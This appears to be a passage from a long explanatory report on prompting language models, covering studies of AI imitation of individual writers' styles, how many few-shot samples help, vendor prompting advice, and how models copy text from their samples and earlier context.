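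The samples helped in every genre, but the high scores for news are misleading because journalists tend to cover their own subjects, and the summary given to the model revealed the subject. Even for articles written without samples, the classifier's top five guesses from 50 journalists included the right one 88% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Samples raised this by only 4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the effect of topic but still conclude that models can approximate a writer's style in news and email. The rise from 29% to 60% for emails is better evidence, because the model had the same summary with and without samples. However, the sample emails may also have supplied names and projects that helped the classifier.

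Only 21% of Gemini's blog imitations passed verification, but models did well on a measure based on features that software can count, such as word categories and sentence patterns. Wang and colleagues used these features to build a statistical profile of each writer. In a follow-up with three of the models and fewer texts, the imitated blog posts were closer to the right blogger's profile than to another blogger's 83% of the time, compared with 82% for genuine posts in the main data. On average, however, imitations were still further from the writer's profile than genuine texts were. The models had apparently picked up enough countable habits to separate one blogger from another, but not enough to pass the verifier, which had learned its own cues from whole texts.

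The follow-up also tested the choice of samples. Samples on the same topic as the new text reduced attribution from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that texts on one topic show less of a writer's range, which fits the argument for varied samples. Samples of similar length to the new text had mixed effects. On Reddit, they raised the share of imitations that passed as human from 11% to 52% but lowered the profile match from 72% to 57%.

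Detector scores are a poor measure of style. Almost none of GPT-4o's news articles passed as human-written on the detector GPTZero, compared with 31% of Gemma's. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is tuned to recognise OpenAI's models.

### Newer models and style embeddings

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in December 2025 and January 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek 3.2. They selected 100 Amazon reviewers with especially consistent styles. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had it write a review of a different kind of product.

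To score the results, Gupta and Ishihara used style embeddings. A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, after training that pushes texts by the same author towards similar lists. The gap between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is zero when the lists point in the same direction. Two genuine reviews by one person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A cutoff of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair, so an imitation passed if it was closer than that to the reviews the model had read.

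Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 1.5%. The other three models never passed. Claude's imitations were 0.377 from the target on average, and those by Grok and the other three were further away. For every model except Gemini, the typical imitation was less like the target's reviews than another customer's review would be.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's reviews with one another, they found 58 sentences that matched word for word. Gemini's imitations contained 743 sentences from the samples under a simple prompt, and 690 under a longer prompt that forbade copying. Gemini also reused one reviewer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", changing only "fitbit" to "the developers". Such copying improves the score from a style embedding, so a good score means little until someone has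 checked for copied text.

The other models mostly copied too little. GPT-5.2 repeated only two or three sentences from the samples, and most models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers themselves did. People repeat their favourite expressions, so a model that avoids all repetition loses part of their style. An instruction not to copy may make this worse.

Imitations were generally closer when a reviewer's samples resembled one another, a pattern that was statistically significant for five of the six models. Unusual styles were not reliably harder or easier to imitate. A developer can still vary the subjects and situations in the samples while keeping the voice the same.

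Gupta and Ishihara didn't test the models without samples, so their results don't show how much the samples helped. They also selected unusually consistent writers, who should be easier to imitate than most. They call their findings a snapshot, and companies have released stronger models since.

### Why verification results conflict

Two studies that had GPT-4o imitate Enron emails reached opposite results. In Wang and colleagues' test, 96% of the imitations passed authorship verification. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) found that six verification methods mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations.

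Subject matter is the most likely explanation. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write each imitation from a summary of a real email, then compared the imitation with that same email. Even without samples, 85% of GPT-4o's emails passed. Zeng and Nini instead had GPT-4o rewrite someone else's text in the target's style. They used the same source text for every target in a genre, so the subject gave no clue to the author. For three of the six methods, they also replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels, which left mainly punctuation and small words such as "of" and "which".

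Zeng and Nini ran the same test on text messages and tweets. The methods rejected the tweets most firmly and the emails least firmly. More elaborate prompts weren't reliably better than a one-sentence request, whether they told the model which linguistic features to watch or had it propose several plans, write five drafts and vote for the best.

Two of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by the wrong person. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to vocabulary, because in all three genres the imitations used a wider range of words and were less repetitive than the imitated people's own writing. Gupta and Ishihara's phrase counts are consistent with this for most of the newer models.

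Other studies have had more success. Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, fooled a verifier in up to 78% of attempts. However, they used only one verifier and imitated five prolific writers of fan fiction, and their success varied widely between writers. One of their methods also trained a small model on the writer's stories, which a configuration file cannot do. According to Zeng and Nini, Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, obtained convincing academic essays from a few samples. Academic prose is fairly close to how tuned models write by default, so this success may not carry over to a chatty blog.

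A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret unless you know the verifier, the genre and whether the two texts share a subject. On present evidence, samples bring a model measurably closer to an ordinary person's style, but careful tests can usually still distinguish its writing from that person's.

### Matching the surface and missing the choices

An imitator can copy a writer's habit but use it incorrectly, as in a criminal case that Zeng and Nini describe. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie, then sent emails in her name to family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists detected the imitation because he used them in a different grammatical role than she did.

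Even when the punctuation is right, a model can miss what the author would choose to say. Suppose that the bicycle shop's owner writes this to a customer:

> The chain's finished. I measured it twice because I didn't believe it. A new one is £18. You don't need the £40 one on the wall, since you only ride to the station.

A model with this note as a sample might write the following about another customer's brakes:

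> Brake pads are finished; I checked them twice. New ones are £15. We also fit a premium set at £30, which will last you longer.

Each note has 28 words in three sentences, with a semicolon in the first sentence and a price in the second. Both use the words "finished" and "twice", and neither has a greeting. A measure that counts such features would rate the imitation highly.

But the owner talks the customer out of the expensive part, for a reason that depends on knowing how the customer rides, while the model's reply is a pitch for it. The owner also measured twice out of disbelief, which is slightly funny. In the model's reply, the second check is "to be sure", which is only reassuring. The owner could correct the sales pitch with a general instruction, such as "recommend the cheapest part that will do the job". The joke is harder to turn into a rule, so more samples might help there.

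The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zeng and Nini would miss much of this problem, because the model got its content from a summary or source text. A shop's assistant has to come up with the content itself, so its replies may sound less like the owner than the scores for emails suggest.

### What human readers notice

People can pick up a striking style quickly. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which online workers read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and then described their own day in the same style. Two attribution models credited their writing to McCarthy half the time. The workers read about as much text as Gupta and Ishihara's models were given, but McCarthy's spare, grim prose is much easier to recognise than an ordinary product review, and the attribution models were older and probably weaker.

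Readers can also like an imitation that isn't especially faithful. The Decoder reported on a study in which professional writers and three AI systems produced passages in the style of 50 famous authors. The judges, 28 writing experts and 131 other readers, didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each passage. The other readers often preferred the quality of the AI's writing even when it came from prompting alone, according to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). The experts' preference shifted towards AI after fine-tuning, which is further training on an author's books. However, preferring a passage is different from finding it true to the author. Models may also know famous authors from their original training, which isn't so for the owner of a bicycle shop.

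Gupta and Ishihara point out that a text can fail verification and still deceive the recipient. The shop's customers have few of the owner's messages to compare it with, so most would probably accept the note about brake pads as genuine. The owner would immediately object to the sales pitch, so customer satisfaction alone is a weak test of whether an assistant writes like the person it imitates.

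## How many sample responses help, and when is it better to have none?

The imitation experiments gave models three to five samples of each person's writing. Researchers have tried other numbers, from none to well over a hundred, but mostly on tasks where a program can mark each answer right or wrong, such as sorting news articles by topic. Those results are only indirect evidence about tone. The companies that make the models increasingly advise developers to write less.

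### Order, format and labels in early models

Few-shot prompting was unreliable in the first models that could do it. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four snippets from film reviews, two labelled positive and two negative, and had them label new ones. Four samples can appear in 24 orders. Some orders gave accuracy above 85%, while others gave around 50%, which is no better than chance.

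A sample order that worked well for one model could be useless for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% with the next size down. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was steady across orders on film reviews but still varied on some other tests. Adding samples raised accuracy, but their order still mattered. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, a fault similar to an assistant apologising to every customer.

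Formatting could matter even more. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the layout of few-shot prompts without changing their meaning. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more samples and instruction tuning didn't remove the problem, and how well a format worked with one model only weakly predicted how well it worked with another.

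But wrong labels often did little harm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the samples with random ones, so that a glowing review might be marked "negative". This barely reduced the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The samples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format.

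If the same is true of tone, a sample easily shows what a reply looks like but not when to reply that way. The bicycle shop needs both, because its assistant should apologise only in some situations. Larger models may be better at learning when. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 research by Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models could follow labels that contradicted what they had learned in training, while smaller ones could not.

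### Order in newer models

Developers have since replaced all of these early models, and order now makes much less difference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 nano. For each task, they drew ten sets of samples, put each set in ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 questions.

Reordering the same samples changed accuracy by about 2.0 percentage points, and switching to different samples changed it by about 2.3. Both figures are standard deviations, or typical distances from the average. Lu and colleagues had also used one of the tests, which covered news topics. Their GPT-2 models had standard deviations of 7 to 12 points on it, compared with 2.7 for reordering in the newer experiment, although the two teams calculated them somewhat differently.

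Li and colleagues emphasise that the order of the samples matters almost as much as the choice of samples. But neither made a large difference on average, which may be more useful for a developer to know. In classification, the choice of samples mattered only 9% more than their order, but on maths problems, where the model writes out a solution, it mattered 46% more. A reply to a customer is also free text, so the choice of samples probably matters more than their order there too, although a maths problem has one right answer and a customer reply usually doesn't.

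Developers can search for a good order. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders on questions with known answers was enough to get within 2% of the best accuracy. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another set, and accuracy levelled off only after the researchers compared the orders on about 250 questions. A small shop that had to judge the tone of 250 replies for each order would gain very little for the effort.

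The position of samples can also change when a developer switches models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, text in the `instructions` setting now comes after the rest of the input, so samples stored there would move from the beginning to the end. OpenAI recommends putting reusable text in a developer message at the beginning, mainly so that its servers can reuse earlier computation.

### How accuracy changes with the number of samples

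Tang and colleagues had seven models sort software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a system does, and non-functional ones, which describe qualities such as speed or security. The prompts contained 0 to 160 labelled requirements. The researchers chose these at random, by similarity of meaning, or by shared distinctive words. The last method worked best for nearly every model.

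On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with about 5 to 20 samples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start. When the models had to sort requirements from the smaller dataset into 12 categories instead of two, both Llama models and Gemma got much worse with more samples. The GPT models didn't get significantly worse, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 samples.

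Tang and colleagues call the decline over-prompting. A configuration file may not match their best results, because it uses the same samples for every customer, while they picked new samples to suit each requirement.

They also relabelled the smaller dataset to match a newer industry standard, and every model then needed fewer samples to reach its best score. They suggest the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training. If so, the result fits the log-odds formula, in which a target that is already fairly likely needs less evidence. However, the relabelling also reduced the categories from 12 to 9, which may have made the task easier.

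Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, looked more closely at small numbers of examples, putting up to eight labelled articles in the prompt. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each topic, precision is the share of articles the model put there that belonged there, and recall is the share of that topic's articles that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, the kind of average used earlier for the register scores.

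The table gives the average F1 over the four topics, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No samples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

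Samples helped Gemini and GPT-4o-mini slightly, but with only 200 articles these gains could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one sample but lost nearly all of that gain with eight. The other two Llama models did best with none. Llama 3.3 70B's scores fell steeply up to two samples, then partly recovered as more were added.

Dwivedi and Soni suggest that one or two samples prompt Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the samples instead of naming a topic, and that further samples bring back short answers. A simpler possible explanation is that one, two or three samples can't cover all four topics, so they give a misleading picture of the possible answers. This would explain why the score was higher at five and eight samples, though not why it stayed below its starting level.

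Dwivedi and Soni also grouped the samples by topic, and Tang and colleagues cite research in which mixing the labels worked better. An unlucky choice of articles probably doesn't explain the whole 27-point fall. When Li and colleagues changed the samples on the same kind of news articles, accuracy varied by only about 3 points, though they tested different models and always included every topic.

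Dwivedi and Soni suggest that Llama 3.1 8B's score fell at eight samples because the longer prompt overwhelmed the model, but eight news articles fill only a small part of its 128,000-token context window. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the same model did best on the smaller dataset with 10 to 20 samples, and beat every other model they tested. The number of samples at which performance starts to fall therefore seems to depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

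### When the marking is at fault

Some of these changes depend on how easily a program can read the answers. Dwivedi and Soni used a parser, a short program that finds the topic in each answer. Their first parser failed on 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers with no samples and on 76% with five. The model's F1 at five samples was therefore only 0.26, which would have suggested that samples made the model almost useless. It was 0.79 after they replaced the parser.

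Dwivedi and Soni believe that Llama 3.1 8B could already recognise the topics but needed one sample to learn how to write the answer. If they are right, its rise from 0.53 to 0.86 came more from writing answers in a readable format than from understanding the topics better.

But their account of the parser has problems. Their example of a typical answer that the first parser failed to read is a long sentence ending in "World". The code they print for that parser searches for a topic name anywhere in the answer, so it should have found the word. They also limited answers to 20 tokens, which would have cut the sentence off before "World". The new parser accepts the first topic name it finds in a longer answer, so it could misread an answer that mentions "business" in passing before choosing another topic. Part of the U-shaped curve may therefore still come from how the answers were marked.

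### Replacing many samples with a summary

A developer with a large collection of samples can also summarise what they have in common. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, gave GPT-4.1 100 or 150 worked examples of a reasoning task and had it write a short guide to solving such problems. They then gave the model this "cheat sheet" in place of the full set, with two examples to show the answer format. The table gives averages over eight tasks.

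| Contents of the prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 examples chosen to resemble the question | 86.9–89.1%, depending on the method | 2,024–2,329 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |

Using the full set of examples instead of eight added 3.9 percentage points. The cheat sheet kept about three-quarters of that gain with under 5% of the tokens. However, the researchers had chosen these eight tasks because many examples helped with them. On the other reasoning tests they tried, including maths and science questions, the full set was never more than one point better than a few examples.

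A summary is easier to correct than a long list of examples. In one task, the model had to say whom a pronoun referred to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence didn't make it clear. It often guessed from common sense when it should have answered "ambiguous". Honda and colleagues found the part of the summary that encouraged this, deleted it and added a rule against using common sense, which raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%.

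The bicycle shop's owner could try the same method with old emails. A model would describe their style, and the owner would correct the description and keep two emails as samples. Honda and colleagues didn't test dialogue or creative writing, but they expect the method to work where texts follow recurring conventions. They suspect models struggle to extract rules that go against common sense. A model might also struggle to notice habits that go against its default assistant style. It could describe the owner as "friendly and concise" and miss the habit of talking customers out of expensive parts.

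### How far these results apply to tone

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification and reasoning tasks, and none of these experiments measured tone, but the argument for including a few samples is probably stronger for tone. If one sample helped Llama 3.1 8B by showing it what an answer looks like, that effect is incidental in a classification test but is much of what a developer wants from a tone sample. The imitation experiments also support using a few samples.

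The argument against many samples is less certain. Bigelow and colleagues saw no U-shaped curve with up to 128 examples of a persona. But they measured only "Yes" or "No" answers, so their results don't show that 128 sample replies would give an assistant a better voice.

A long list of samples could also improve the tone of replies while making their content worse. The shop's assistant still has to give the right price and recognise whose fault a bent wheel is, and these tasks are closer to classification than to style. A developer who judged only the tone could miss this. On current evidence, a handful of varied samples is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has established the best number for tone.

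### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends a few examples that closely match real use and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns, as it might from the bicycle shop's three complaints. It also recommends putting the examples in tags so that the model can distinguish them from instructions. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this advice.

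Anthropic adds that the style of a prompt can influence the style of the reply. For example, removing Markdown (the symbols that produce headings and bullet points) from the prompt can reduce Markdown in the model's answers. So even without sample responses, a prompt's wording can act as an example. Writing a persona file as a list of terse commands may weaken an instruction to be relaxed and conversational.

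OpenAI puts more emphasis on brevity. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to describe a good result and let the model work out how to reach it. It warns that instructions written for older models can add noise or make answers mechanical, and it reserves words such as "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions. The guide's two suggested personalities, one steady and one more expressive, are a few short paragraphs each and contain no sample replies.

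OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that, in a sample of internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, cut token use by 41–66% and reduced costs by 33–67%. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. The advice they support covers repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so they don't show how much removing examples contributes. They also don't measure tone.

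OpenAI advises developers to start from a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and repeat the same tests after each change. Examples should stay if they express a product requirement or correct a weakness the developer has measured. Examples of a distinctive voice could meet either condition.

The same guide warns that labels such as "friendly" and "empathetic" are ambiguous. It recommends describing particular choices, such as acknowledging a customer's problem before giving the next step and offering reassurance only where it is relevant. Such an instruction would help the bicycle shop more than "be warm" because it also specifies what to do and when.

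OpenAI's newer guides continue to steer tone with short blocks of instructions. The style prompts suggested in *Using GPT-6* include a list of stock phrases to avoid, but no sample of good writing. The guide reports that GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models but can also be more sensitive to files such as AGENTS.md, and it strongly recommends checking these files for text that could influence the model's behaviour. A careless line or an outdated sample may therefore have more effect than before.

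A model's default style can also change from one version to the next. OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-6.2 to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is already more concise by default. Anthropic gives similar advice about formatting. Claude Fable 5.1 uses less of it than earlier models, so an old instruction to avoid bullet points can remove structure that an answer needs. Samples written to correct an earlier model's habits could cause the same problem, though neither company has published a test of this.

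### Do Anthropic's two positions on examples conflict?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It had previously advised developers to give models examples of how to use tools, but found that such examples confine its newest models to a limited range of approaches. It now recommends designing tools whose options make their correct use clear. For instance, a model can infer how to use a to-do list that accepts only the statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed".

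This mostly concerns a different task from Anthropic's advice that examples are a reliable way to steer a model, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A coding agent has to choose among many possible actions, and the best one may look nothing like the examples. A developer who writes samples for tone usually wants to limit the range of replies, so the same narrowing that can hurt tool use can help with tone. Anthropic still generally recommends examples in the guide that now covers Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

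The distinction isn't absolute, because a sample reply often contains a decision as well as a tone. Each of the bicycle shop's samples, for example, offers a free remedy. Anthropic's warning about tool examples may also apply to such decisions in customer service.

The size of the cut to Claude Code's prompt is weak evidence about samples for tone, because Anthropic removed rules as well as examples and reported results on coding evaluations, which aren't designed to show whether an assistant sounds like a particular person. The old prompt included a rule to write no comments in code by default and to keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic replaced this rule with "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", so the existing code now acts as a set of samples that differs from project to project.

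Anthropic also advises developers to supply a mock-up of a web page instead of a written description, because a mock-up generally produces better results. OpenAI says that a visual reference can supply details that are hard to put into words. Both companies still recommend examples when a description would leave out something important. Sample responses are therefore a good way to convey the bicycle shop owner's sense of humour, but a written instruction is enough to set a limit of three sentences.

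### Giving the reason for a rule

Anthropic recommends explaining the reason for an instruction. For software that reads replies aloud, a developer might write "NEVER use ellipses", but Anthropic considers it more effective to add that the text-to-speech engine won't be able to pronounce them. Anthropic says Claude can generalise from the explanation.

Like OpenClaw's reason for preferring `trash` to `rm`, the reason here extends the rule to more cases and also limits it. It applies to anything a speech engine would read badly, which might include emoji, tables, web addresses and unfamiliar abbreviations, but not to a document the listener wants to print. To convey this through samples, a developer would need to show several of these cases, and the model would still have to infer that the common problem was pronunciation. It could equally conclude that the developer just prefers plain text.

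Anthropic gives no test results for its example. Developers can also specify a voice more precisely with a sample than with a reason. Giving a reason works best when the developer cares about a consequence, such as text that sounds wrong when spoken, and can't list every case in advance.

### Choosing samples for the bicycle shop

Following this advice, the shop might begin with a file that has no sample responses:

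> Answer the customer's question first, in no more than three sentences.
>
> If we caused the problem, say what went wrong and apologise once. Don't apologise otherwise, because an apology for nothing sounds insincere.
>
> Repair our own mistakes for free, and quote a price for any other damage.

These instructions cover the Saturday opening hours and the bent wheel, both of which the original samples left unclear, and they are shorter than the original file. If the assistant now gives the right answers but sounds bland, adding samples might help. The note about the worn-out chain would be a good first choice because its joke is hard to describe.

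The owner could then add samples one at a time, each answering a different kind of request, and keep those that improve the model's replies to requests that aren't in the samples. Adding three more replies to complaints could be worse than having no samples if they make the model treat every message as a complaint. If the shop only wanted formal replies, it might not need samples, because tuned models already tend to write formally.

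## What do models copy that the writer did not want copied?

A sample reply that gives the bicycle shop's assistant the right voice also has a particular opening, length and topic, and includes a decision about who pays. The model may copy any of these into other replies. It may also repeat text that the owner included only as a warning, such as a reply labelled as bad or a phrase the owner told it not to use.

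### Copying the answer to a similar request

Min and colleagues found that wrong labels on samples reduced accuracy only slightly, but they chose their samples at random. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) chose samples that closely resembled the review the model had to label, and random labels then reduced accuracy much more.

Lyu and colleagues use the term "copying effect" for a model's tendency to repeat the answer attached to the sample most like the current request. To isolate the effect, they put the test review itself among the samples, with either the right label or the wrong one. GPT-J repeated the sample's label 91% of the time when it was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong. The larger GPT-NeoX repeated it 94% and 82% of the time, respectively.

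Suppose a customer of the bicycle shop rides over broken glass and gets a flat tyre. The closest sample is the reply about a flat, in which the shop blames a weak sidewall and offers a different make at no charge. A model that copies this answer would get the cause wrong and give away a tyre. Facts true for only one customer are therefore risky in a sample, especially if other customers will ask about similar problems.

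*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines copy bias more strictly, as a wrong answer that also appears as the answer to one of the samples. In the paper's main test, a prompt might pair "New York" with 2 and "Lyon" with 1, and the model has to work out that each number is the name's vowel count. The answer for "Florida" is 3, so answering 1 or 2 is a copying error.

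On three other simple tasks, including forming plurals, most errors by three models with up to 1.3 billion parameters were copies. Ali and colleagues used the vowel task to find the neurons (individual units of the network) that contributed most to copying. Switching off a small share of these neurons improved results on other tasks too, so copying seems to be partly separate from recognising the task. Ali and colleagues found copying mainly in smaller models, but large ones also do it. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reused hundreds of whole sentences when imitating Amazon reviewers.

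### Reading too much or too little into the samples

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 four sample film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked what instruction had produced the labels. Some of its answers were too specific, such as judging whether a review of a comedy was positive. Others were too vague, such as giving an overall evaluation of a text. The researchers call these errors over-interpretation and over-simplification.

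A model might read too much into the bicycle shop's three complaints and adopt the rule "always apologise", or read too little into them and conclude only that it should be nice to customers. In the second case, it could write "So sorry to hear that! We're always happy to help", which is friendly and short but leaves out the plain statement of what went wrong that the owner cares about.

Fan and colleagues reduced these errors with pairs of samples. They took a review, changed as few words as possible to reverse its meaning, and used both versions. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy with 12 film reviews as samples.

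| How the researchers chose the samples | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95.6% | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Most similar to the review being tested | 96.3% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Minimally edited pairs | 95.4% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

The pairs made no real difference on film reviews but helped on reviews of other things, where samples chosen for similarity did harm. This matters for a configuration file, because most requests won't resemble its samples. The experiment tested only one model from 2023, on tasks with fixed labels, but it is easy to apply the idea to replies:

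> To a customer whose wheel buckled the day after we fitted it: "I'm sorry, we left the spokes loose. Bring it in and we'll straighten it for free."
>
> To a customer whose wheel buckled when they hit a kerb: "We can straighten that. Bring it in any day this week, and it'll be £20."

The requests differ only in the cause of the damage, so the cause is the obvious explanation for both the apology and the price.

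### When one good answer crowds out the others

Even a sample with no flaws can narrow the range of a model's replies. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, collected 50 answers from each of three commercial models to questions that real users had asked. They then put one of the model's own answers into the context, as if the model had already given it several times, and collected 50 more. The table shows the average number of different answers out of 50 on one set of questions.

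| Model | No earlier answer | Answer shown twice | Answer shown five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 33.8 | 7.9 |

In one case, Gemini was given the same answer about a slimming pill five times, and 44 of its next 50 answers were identical. The test is extreme because the user keeps asking exactly the same question. Ordinary samples probably have a smaller effect, and a shop owner may not mind if the assistant always gives the Saturday hours in the same words.

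The narrowing does more harm when a task has several good solutions. Nam and colleagues showed models a correct but unusual solution to each of five programming problems. After seeing that solution five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts on three of the problems. This gives some independent support to Anthropic's warning about examples of tool use.

### Mistakes that stay in the context

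A model's earlier replies stay in the context window, so they can act as samples that the writer did not choose. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and edited the record of their earlier answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant to this effect, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected.

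Reasoning doesn't always fully protect models, though. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models an incorrect draft solution and told them to check it before writing their own. The table averages the models' results on four sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
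| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points on sets of 10 to 21 problems each, while the weakest in the table lost about two-thirds of its accuracy. The problems were also harder than those in the running-total test, which may explain why reasoning helped less.

Cheng and colleagues then told models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the rejected draft than solutions written without seeing a draft.

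A labelled bad example in a configuration file works like these labelled drafts, so the label may not fully stop the model from copying it. The comparison isn't exact, because a wrong proof can contain useful steps that a model has reason to reuse. Labels can also work well. In one experiment, harmful samples had no effect when researchers labelled them as negative examples. Nobody seems to have tested labelled bad examples of tone, so for now it makes sense to keep them short. If the owner dislikes only the phrase "any inconvenience caused", quoting a whole bad reply would also show the model that reply's length, layout and opening.

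### Why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed

When an agent's tool call fails, the software running the agent usually adds the call and the error message to the conversation and lets the model continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that the model then became more likely to try the same call again, even though the error message should make this less likely. This happened in all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

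The failed call could have this effect because the model copies it or because the model misunderstands the error. To separate the two, Gumaan also measured what happened when a neutral message, "Call recorded", followed the call. The change in the log-probability of repeating the call then splits into two parts:

copying = log P(call | call and neutral message in context) − log P(call | neither in context)

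understanding = log P(call | call and error in context) − log P(call | call and neutral message in context)

If a model made good use of the error message, the second part would be strongly negative. In a simulated office with tools for calendars, contacts and files, the total change averaged +17.4 for a whole call, and copying accounted for 83% of it. The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and settings. In a separate test of three of the models on repairing programs, error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but copying far outweighed this effect.

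When the models chose among four calls, their average probability of picking the failed one rose from 6% to 54% after the failure. Adding the correct setting to the error message made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. A note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, which suggests that the improvement came from removing the original text.

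Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks on its own.

| What happened after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and error stayed in the context | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A description replaced the call | 16% | 33% |
| The software deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
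| The call and error stayed, but the software blocked exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repetition. The model always output its most probable next token, so it made the same call when put back in the same situation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the mistake may also still have consequences outside the conversation, and deletion leaves the agent with no record of them.

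The instruction's effect on repetition could be due to chance, although the model solved more tasks with it. Gumaan doesn't explain that improvement. Neither replacing the call nor blocking repeats helped the model solve more tasks, partly because such a small model often wrote ordinary prose when it should have called a tool.

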